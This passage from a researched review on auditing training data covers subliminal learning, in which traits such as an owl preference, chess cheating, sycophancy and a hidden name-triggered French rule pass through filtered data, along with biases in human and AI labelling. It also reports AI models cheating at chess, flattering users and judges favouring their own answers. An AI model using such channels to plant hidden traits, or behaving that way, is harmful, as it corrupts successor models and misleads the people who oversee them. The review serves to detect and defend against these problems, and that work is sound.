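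The runaway headings show that a model can learn unintended differences between chosen and rejected responses. If 10 percent of chosen responses and 30 percent of rejected ones mention the licensing authority, the trained model might stop mentioning it altogether. Benchmark gains from weak pairs are little evidence that such pairs can teach a value that both responses lack.

### Traits that readers cannot see

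Some traits pass from a generator to a trained model through text in which no reader would find them. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure, here with owls as the trait:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
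3. They delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the model, the student, on the remaining replies without showing it the instruction.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1, the student chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students of a neutral teacher. Harmful traits can also pass from teacher to student. In another of their experiments, a student proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

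A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher got its trait from fine-tuning, which changed its weights by a small amount *d*. On any input *x*, its output then differs from the original model's by about *J(x)d*, where *J(x)* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A student that starts from the original weights and takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference moves by *u* = *ηJ(x)*<sup>T</sup>*J(x)d*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

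$$d \cdot u = \eta \, \lVert J(x)d \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The step can never point away from the teacher's change, whether *x* is about owls or numbers. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights, because its *J(x)* is then different. A teacher that follows an instruction has not changed its weights, so its effect on the student needs another explanation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes evidence that such an instruction acts much like a fixed shift in the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar shift.

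Nief and colleagues doubt that the channel is robust. They trained most of their students with LoRA, which reduces computation by freezing the original weights and training a small adapter. The adapter's rank determines its size. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction during training. A student trained under an instruction naming it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers under the same instruction, but in 13.0 percent with no instruction. The rate before training was 8.9 percent.

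*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that much of this fragility came from the training settings. With a suitable learning rate and more data, the trait appeared at every rank, and also when all the weights were trained on up to a million examples. Repeating the same 10,000 examples passed on the trait less effectively than adding new ones, so a large and varied dataset offers no protection by itself.

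In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used data closer to an ordinary instruction dataset. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 general instructions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. A fresh copy trained on these answers counted correctly 44.1 percent of the time, up from 27.3 percent. A control copy, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, stayed at 26.6 percent. Training on the counting model's answers with adapters only on the attention layers, which is unusual, raised accuracy to 59.8 percent.

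They also used lists of numbers to transmit a tendency to cheat at chess. Students cheated in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. However, those students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which published text datasets normally don't include. A hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contains a female name did pass through plain text, but this took 4.5 million rows, and the rule took effect in at most 17 percent of prompts with such names.

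### How closely the models must match

Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer between model families. Nemotron, a model from another developer, scored 9.5 percent after training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.3 percent after training on the control answers. It could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 percent. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that transfer requires the teacher and student to share their starting weights.

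Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that this is too strict. They counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than every control student was. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students passed this test, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19 percent passed, but the median gain was only 0.8 points. Chance would seldom produce a pass rate above about 2 percent. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14 percent passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

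Most of these models had a billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training had gone on long enough to damage the models' general language ability. A close match between the generator and the trained model is therefore a warning sign, though using less similar models reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Preference data can carry traits between unrelated models much more strongly. Hu and colleagues used a selection method that scores each existing pair by how much an instruction *s* increases a model's preference for the chosen response *y*<sup>+</sup> over the rejected response *y*<sup>−</sup>:

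$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x, s)}{p(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}$$

If the chosen response leads by 0.5 without the instruction and by 2.0 with it, *w* is 1.5. Using an instruction to be extremely sycophantic, researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from a real dataset and trained five models on them with DPO. All five, including four unrelated to the model that scored the pairs, became more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection. The scoring model wrote none of the responses, so an audit that checks only who wrote a dataset's text can miss the influence of a model that chose which examples to keep.

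### Tests and records

Some tests can find a hidden trait before training. Hu and colleagues search for the standing instruction that would make a dataset's answers most probable under the original model. On number lists from four teacher models, each with a favourite animal, the recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method worked even on data that had failed to change a student model trained on it. It was less reliable when the researchers had created the teacher's trait by altering its activations, and on the sycophantic pairs some runs recovered only generic instructions. *From Data to Behavior* describes a way to predict unintended behaviour by feeding an average of the data's internal representations into the model before fine-tuning, which takes about 20 percent of the computation that fine-tuning needs.

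An auditor who has the resources to train models can use Dubiński and colleagues' control, which trains one copy of the model on the dataset's answers and another on a trusted generator's answers to the same prompts. The comparison should cover more than the trait the auditor suspects, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. It should also include the probabilities of key answers. In one run described in the LessWrong reply, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand training steps before the model began to give that answer.

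All these tests are easier if the developer recorded where each example came from. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) sorts instruction data into organic examples, which people wrote, converted ones, which come from existing corpora or knowledge sources, and synthetic ones, with hybrids between them. For synthetic text, an auditor needs more detail:

| Record for each example | Invented entry | What it lets the auditor do |
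|---|---|---|
| Origin of the prompt and of the answer | Prompt from a user, answer from a model | Grade the two separately |
| Generator and exact version | FamilyHelper 2.1 | Compare error rates between generators |
| Ancestry of the generator | Fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B on customer chats | Check for a shared base with the model in training |
| Standing instruction and settings | "Be warm and supportive", temperature 0.7 | Look for traits the instruction may have passed on |
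| Models that edited or selected the example | A second model kept the top 30 percent | Check the selector as well as the writer |

The ancestry entry is necessary because models with different product names can share a base model. A developer training Llama 3.1 8B might treat FamilyHelper as an outside source even though it is a modified copy of the same model. If the records for part of a dataset are missing, the developer can have a known generator answer those prompts again, which may take less work than establishing that the old answers are safe.

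## Checking the labels that people gave

Even a judge from the target population can give a label that doesn't reflect their view. They may misread the question, hurry, or have no view. The label looks the same in each case, so the auditor has to consider how people arrive at an answer.

### From the question to the click

Eckman and colleagues describe four steps in answering a survey question: comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping. Each can fail when a judge is asked to pick the more helpful of two responses about the 81-year-old father, one suggesting a calm talk and the other telling the user to report him today.

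During comprehension, the judge has to understand the question and read both responses. Survey respondents tend to skip instructions and definitions, especially when they think they already know what a word means. The labelling screen for InstructGPT put extra information about three of its questions behind links or pop-ups, so some workers may never have read it.

Retrieval means calling to mind whatever bears on the choice, such as the licensing rules or a parent's last years of driving. A judge who doesn't know the rules can't notice that a response gets them wrong, and one who read about a fatal crash that morning may think of little else. Integration means weighing what was retrieved to reach a view. A judge can save effort here by going by something visible at a glance, such as length or friendliness. Mapping means fitting the view to the buttons on the screen. Someone who privately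 prefers the blunt response may click the kind one because it seems more decent.

Survey researchers say that respondents are satisficing when they settle for a good-enough answer instead of working through all four steps. Some respondents take the first reasonable option, and others choose the same position on the screen every time, which in preference data could mean always clicking the left-hand response. Respondents also learn to avoid answers that lead to more questions. Judges who have to write an explanation each time they mark a response as unsafe may mark fewer responses that way.

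The order of items also affects judgments. A slightly rude response can seem polite after ten hostile ones, which is called a contrast effect. Opinions are especially sensitive to order because people often form them only when asked.

Groups may also understand the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning analysis, which looks for questions that groups answer differently even though they otherwise answer alike. Suppose English- and French-speaking judges agree on 90 pairs when asked which response is kinder, but differ by 25 percentage points on ten similar pairs when asked which is more "considerate". The word, or its translation, is then a more likely cause of the gap than a difference in values.

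### Random and directional errors

How much harm these failures do depends on whether they push the labels in one direction. Suppose 70 percent of people truly prefer response A, and a random 20 percent of labels are flipped. The share of labels for A is then

$$0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.62$$

The majority label is still correct, but a reward model fitted to these labels would give A a lead of 0.49 points instead of 0.85. It would take about three times as many of these labels to establish that A is ahead with the same confidence as error-free labels.

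In another pair, only 45 percent prefer A, but it is the longer response, and a fifth of the other 55 percent choose it for its length:

$$0.45 + 0.20 \times 0.55 = 0.56$$

Most labels in the file now favor A, although most people prefer B. The result is worse than in the first pair, even though only 11 percent of the labels are wrong, compared with 20 percent there. More labels would not correct it.

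Asking the same judges to label the same items again reveals random errors but not consistent bias. If each label has an independent 20 percent chance of being flipped, a judge's two answers will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge who always chooses by length will give the same answer both times.

### How the screen changes the labels

The layout of a labelling screen can cause directional errors. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task and collected three labels per tweet in each version.

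| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

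The single screen produced the fewest labels for both hate speech and offensive language, as one would expect if people tick one box and move on. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it takes the fewest clicks. People found less offensive language when they judged it only after finishing a round on hate speech, perhaps because they were tired.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an older language model often used for classification, on the labels from each version. They tested the models on labels pooled from all five versions and measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 percent. For offensive language, the models trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2 percent and the others scored between 79.2 and 80.2. The predictions of the two groups differed more than one would expect from these scores. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and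 1 is perfect agreement, the single-screen models agreed with the others at 0.68 to 0.75, while the others agreed with each other at 0.86 or more. For hate speech, no version stood out.

An earlier experiment by Beck and co-authors, which Kern and colleagues summarize, found a larger effect of question order. People labelled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 percent when it came second. In a later study by the same group, people flagged fewer tweets as the task went on, but the design couldn't show whether boredom or contrast with earlier tweets was the cause.

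Some developers show annotators a label suggested by an AI model and ask them to correct it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct ones. They were 68 percent accurate, compared with 66 percent for the others, but the difference disappeared after controlling for other factors. An auditor who checked only accuracy would therefore not see that the extra work had moved the labels toward the AI's answers.

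Participants who distrusted AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People corrected 82 percent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. For subjective tasks, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that a language model's suggestions shifted 410 annotators' labels toward the model's own and saved no time.

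These are all classification tasks, in which people sort or check one item at a time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference pairs usually have no true label. The percentages therefore don't transfer to preference data. A screen that made judges stricter about everything might hardly affect preferences, since they would be stricter about both responses. Effects that favour one response should carry over. For example, putting the question "Does either response ignore a danger?" just before "Which is better?" favours the response that mentions other road users. A suggested label also favours one response.

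### When there may be no preference to record

The wording and layout would matter less if judges arrived with firm preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't, and they distinguish four kinds of answer:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers because the task requires it. They would exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that a judge puts together on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. It carries some information, but a better question might get more.
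- A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, as when a judge misreads the screen. The developer should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference holds up over time and across wordings, though it may still be weak. This is the kind to train on.

To see which kinds occur, they looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In 136 of the 683 such pairs of ratings they found in PRISM (20 percent), the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. But fewer than half of those 136 pairs involved identical responses, and different responses can deserve different scores. When they also required the same model, 44 cases remained.

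They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A response that only repeated the user's words received scores of 47 and 1.

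The results partly follow from the coding rules. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible reason for a preference, so all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into that class, and none of the four cases about contested values did. The results are therefore better evidence that people lack preferences about greetings than that they lack preferences about values. PRISM's participants also scored a model's first reply alongside replies from other models, so a greeting might have scored lower because the other replies were better. The researchers classified only inconsistent ratings, so they can't estimate how common each kind of answer is overall.

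Their second test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. That pair may not have been fully equivalent, since the second version mentioned maximizing power output, which could sound like ordinary engineering.

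### What filtering out inconsistent raters does

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistent raters affect the overall result. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

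They report that removing highly inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and reverses the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistent raters bias the results rather than just adding random noise, because they tend to judge more permissively.

Their detailed results show smaller effects of filtering. The 13 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping one half would move the overall average about half as far, or 6.6 points. To study majority verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters at random. Using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 percent, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6 percent apparently comes from adding these two counts and dividing by 150.

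It is also doubtful whether the ratio measures inconsistency. Li and colleagues chose prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. For example, two people might rate five self-harm prompts of increasing severity, one giving 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the other 85, 90, 90, 95 and 90. If the first person grades every theme this way, their ratio will be close to 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The second person, who reacts to the topic, will look consistent if they give lower scores on other themes. Raters like this also give high scores to harmless prompts on alarming topics, which could explain why the "consistent" half found more harm.

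Filtering on the ratio removes the more permissive raters, whatever the ratio measures. Their opinions belong in the dataset if the target is the public's judgment. Weighting by age, gender or politics would not restore the balance, because these traits hardly predicted which raters were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

Real changes of mind can look like errors too. Someone might prefer the gentle response after an argument with their father and the blunt one after reading about a crash. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on. They want to distinguish such preferences from answers that reflect no preference and answers that depend on wording or order. One way is to show judges their two conflicting answers and ask why they differ. The dataset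 should keep both answers if the judges defend both, but one is an error if they say they misread the screen.

### Annotators who use AI

Some labels in a "human" dataset may come from a chatbot. OpenAI uses thousands of contractors to help improve its models, and Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. They had used it on evaluation tasks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The same article reported that internal rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing tool Grammarly and even AI detectors.

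Most estimates of how often this happens concern written answers in online studies. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9 percent submitted text they had apparently not typed themselves. Stanford GSB describes a survey of around 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used AI for some of their survey answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) mentions a pilot study in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question.

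These figures measure different things. People who admit to having used AI at some point may not use it in every study, and people also copy and paste for reasons other than using AI. The 9 percent is the most direct estimate, but it would miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer. None of the figures covers preference labels, where a single click leaves no text to examine.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, most often because of their style or because the worker finished unusually fast. Twenty-five of the 44 excluded such answers, and six kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

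Ordinary quality checks may favour workers who outsource their answers to a chatbot. In the keystroke study, participants who appeared to have done so outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Judges who consult the same chatbot will also tend to agree, which makes their labels look reliable. The resulting error skews the labels towards the chatbot's choices. If 9 percent of judges copy a chatbot that always picks A, and the rest are evenly divided, A will get 54.5 percent of the labels.

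### Checks to run

The simplest check is to have annotators rate some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents per rating, so 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The researchers consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to assess one annotator. However, if an annotator gives the same rating on 14 of 20 repeats, the agreement rate is 70 percent with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the auditor shouldn't remove anyone on that evidence alone. The agreement rate across all 500 repeats is far more precise.

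Swapping the order of the responses shows how many judges choose by position. Suppose judges choose the gentler response 70 percent of the time when it comes first and 45 percent when it comes second. If some judges always pick the first response and the rest ignore the order, the 25-point difference is the share who choose by position. Only the other 75 percent ever choose the gentler response when it comes second, so 45/75, or 60 percent, of them prefer it. Averaging the two orders gives 57.5 percent. Randomizing the order therefore turns a directional error into a random one, but that error still pulls the result toward 50 percent.

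The auditor can test whether the wording of the question affects the judges' choices by asking a random half which response is more helpful and the other half which would leave the user better able to decide. If 70 percent of the first group choose the gentler response but only 58 percent of the second do, the developer has to decide which question matches the target. A similar experiment can test whether judges favor a response because it is longer. An editor shortens the longer response without removing any advice, and a new group of judges compares it with the same alternative. If a much smaller share of judges choose the shortened version, that suggests people were choosing the original for its length.

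Auditors can use timing records to find labels that were given too quickly to be real judgments. Reading two 250-word responses takes about two minutes, so a judge who answers in eight seconds can't have read both. The records are less useful for ranking the remaining judges. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between total time and accuracy, although slower participants were somewhat more accurate after controlling for other factors. Before deleting the fast labels, auditors should count them by topic, as they would any other missing answers.

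## Checking the labels that AI judges gave

An AI judge labels a preference pair by completing a text built from the developer's template, which contains instructions, the prompt and the two responses under neutral headings such as A and B. The judge writes a verdict, sometimes after a few sentences of reasoning, and a script extracts A or B from the reply. The instructions may be only "choose the more helpful response" or a list of principles to apply, as in Constitutional AI, the method with which Anthropic introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback".

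A rubric divides the verdict into criteria. For the question about the 81-year-old father, the criteria might be whether a response weighs his independence against other people's safety, states the licensing rules correctly and leaves the decision to the user. The judge scores both responses on each criterion, and the script marks the one with the higher total as chosen. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares judges that read a whole rubric at once with judges that get a separate request for each criterion. Separate requests cost more, but they guard against a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others.

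The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more and an AI label costs less than one cent. Labelling 60,000 pairs would cost about $60,000 or more with people and less than $600 with an AI judge. At that price a developer can ask the same question many times, but repetition adds little when the judge gives nearly the same answer each time. The textbook calls synthetic preference data "low-noise and high-bias". If 40 annotators label equal numbers of pairs and one always picks the longer response, that bias affects 2.5 percent of the labels. The same bias in an AI judge can affect every label in the dataset, so the judge's errors are more likely to be in the same direction than random.

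### Position and length

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. It measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the win share of the response shown first was from 50 percent. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons that human experts also judged, the bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 12.5 points, so models from the same family can differ greatly.

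Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also very consistent, with reliability across repeated runs of 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 is perfect. As with human judges, asking them again doesn't reveal a systematic bias.

Low position bias on one set of pairs doesn't guarantee low bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports an order-swapping test of the same model on SummEval, a collection of news summaries. Among 908 cases with signs of order dependence, the model chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in one. An auditor therefore has to run the test on the dataset's own pairs.

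The order of the options within a rubric also affects which response a judge ranks first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) ranked several responses to each prompt, first with the options in a fixed order and then with the order balanced. Even with the least biased judge, the top-ranked response changed in 21 to 38 percent of cases. A developer who keeps only the best response to each prompt would therefore often have kept a different one if the order had been balanced. Shuffling the options prevents the error from always favouring the same option.

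Length bias seems to have shrunk a lot. For all 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length, far lower than studies from 2023 suggest. They used a single comparison template and warn against concluding that the problem is solved. A low correlation can also hide a bias. If the longer responses in a dataset are mostly padded and worse, a judge's preference for length could cancel out its preference for quality. The shortening test for human judges avoids this problem and costs very little to run with an AI judge.

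### When the judge is related to the writer

Several studies have found that AI judges choose their own answers even when those answers are wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a simpler explanation. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right solution, so it might choose a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. They measured how often a judge preferred its own inferior answer to a better one, and subtracted how often it preferred another model's equally inferior answer. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference.

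The remainder can still be large. These are results for three judges from one family on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions:

| Judge | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over votes for another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

To reduce harmful self-preference, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) recommends using larger judges and letting judges reason before they answer. The larger Qwen judges made fewer such errors, but more of those errors were specific to their own answers. Roytburg and colleagues also found little evidence that reasoning helps once the control is in place.

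Telling an AI judge who wrote a response can by itself bias the judge's score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges didn't favour their own work when they weren't told who had produced it. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to work marked as their own and lower scores to work marked as another's, whether or not the labels were true. A labelling template should therefore leave out the generator's name, and a script should remove phrases in which a response identifies its model.

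Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a model because that model was trained on output from the judge or a related model. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other on two benchmarks.

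The leakage score is based on how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60 percent of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40 percent, the average is 50 and GPT-4o's excess is 10/50, or 20 percent. The score is the mean of the two judges' excesses. With Mistral 7B as the student, it was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't always reveal the problem, perhaps because some judges have similar preferences.

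For GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell as the judge became more distantly related to the generator:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students learned by imitating the generators' answers. When the researchers instead used DPO to train a student on pairs that the generators had only labelled, the score was 5.2 percent. Labels therefore seem to pass on a judge's preferences less strongly than answers do.

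The judges did little better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' responses, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4 percent of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their style roughly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Much of the leakage therefore seems to come from style. The score compares two judges with each other rather than with people, so it can't show which of them is further from human judgment. An audit should record the ancestry of the judges as well as that of each generator.

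### Comparing AI labels with human ones

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the judges matched human experts in 79 to 85 percent of comparisons. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51, and the researchers attribute the gap between kappa and percentage agreement to chance agreement. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because 85 percent agreement on three equally likely outcomes (A, B or a tie) would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages exclude comparisons that the humans called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Much of the gap may therefore come from judges choosing a winner where people saw a tie, an error that the percentages don't count.

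The best judge also depends on the test. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked near the bottom on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness. A developer who picks a judge from a single ranking may pick one that does badly on the questions in the dataset.

Agreement between AI and human labels matters only because the labels are used to train models, so some researchers compare models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with AI feedback performed about as well as those trained with human feedback on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue.

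In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result when they selected extra preference pairs for a reward model. Selecting with AI judges alone raised the model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for human annotators. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled improved on plain AI labelling by 0.9 points.

A second experiment suggests that much of the human advantage came from how people worked:

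| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No extra pairs (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Guidelines written for each pair as well | 72.1 |
| Search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol as well | 74.2 |

People with no help added just 0.4 points. Before this experiment, the three subsets of pairs had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart, so the choice of pairs could explain that gain. The best "human" labels also came from people who consulted AI models but made the final decision themselves. An auditor comparing the two kinds of label should therefore record what information and tools each judge had. These scores also come from general benchmarks and don't measure fidelity to a particular dataset's target.

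### Why agreement among AI judges is weak evidence

Developers often have several AI judges label each pair and keep the pairs on which the judges agree. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students labelled 720 items from HH-RLHF, with two students labelling each item. Their agreement, measured by a kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, was between 0.38 and 0.48 depending on the task. Agreement between language models was 0.75 for one pair of models and above 0.8 for the rest. The models agreed less with people than people did with each other, and the models and people rarely disagreed on the same items.

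Those models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the pairs were a model and its own instruction-tuned version. The researchers also derived the labels from how predictable the two responses were to each model, without asking it for a judgment. But newer and more typical judges show the same pattern. On all seven sets of graded ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch examined, the AI judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies, agreement was 0.66 among one group of judges and 0.31 between those judges and people.

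*TaP* (2025) reports agreement above 90 percent among AI annotators and about 80 percent among people. Judges can agree because they make the same errors, so the higher figure does not show that the AI labels are better. Suppose three judges each choose the right response 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 73 percent of pairs, and about 1 in 700 of those verdicts is wrong. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every pair, and 10 percent of the verdicts are wrong.

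Real judges fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges' votes with trusted labels and calculated how strongly their errors correlate. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21. By the design-effect formula, they provided as much information as about 3.5 independent judges:

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

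More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, since the errors of frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 within the Gemini family. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, so using judges from one developer is still a poor choice.

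The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six frontier judges alone. But the more independent panel wasn't always more accurate. On the same pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent.

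### Total Evaluation Error

Besides checking whether judges share errors, a developer needs to know how much a result would change with a different judge or a differently worded instruction. Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* presents the Total Evaluation Error framework, which estimates this from a small pilot. Several judges assess the same items under several wordings of the instruction, with repeated runs. A statistical model then divides the variance in the scores among items, judges, wordings, repeated runs and their interactions. For example, an item-by-judge interaction arises when one judge is unusually strict about only certain answers.

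The framework then projects how precise the average score would be with more of each ingredient. With *N* items, *M* judges and *V* wordings, the main terms are

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording} \times \text{judge}}}{VM}$$

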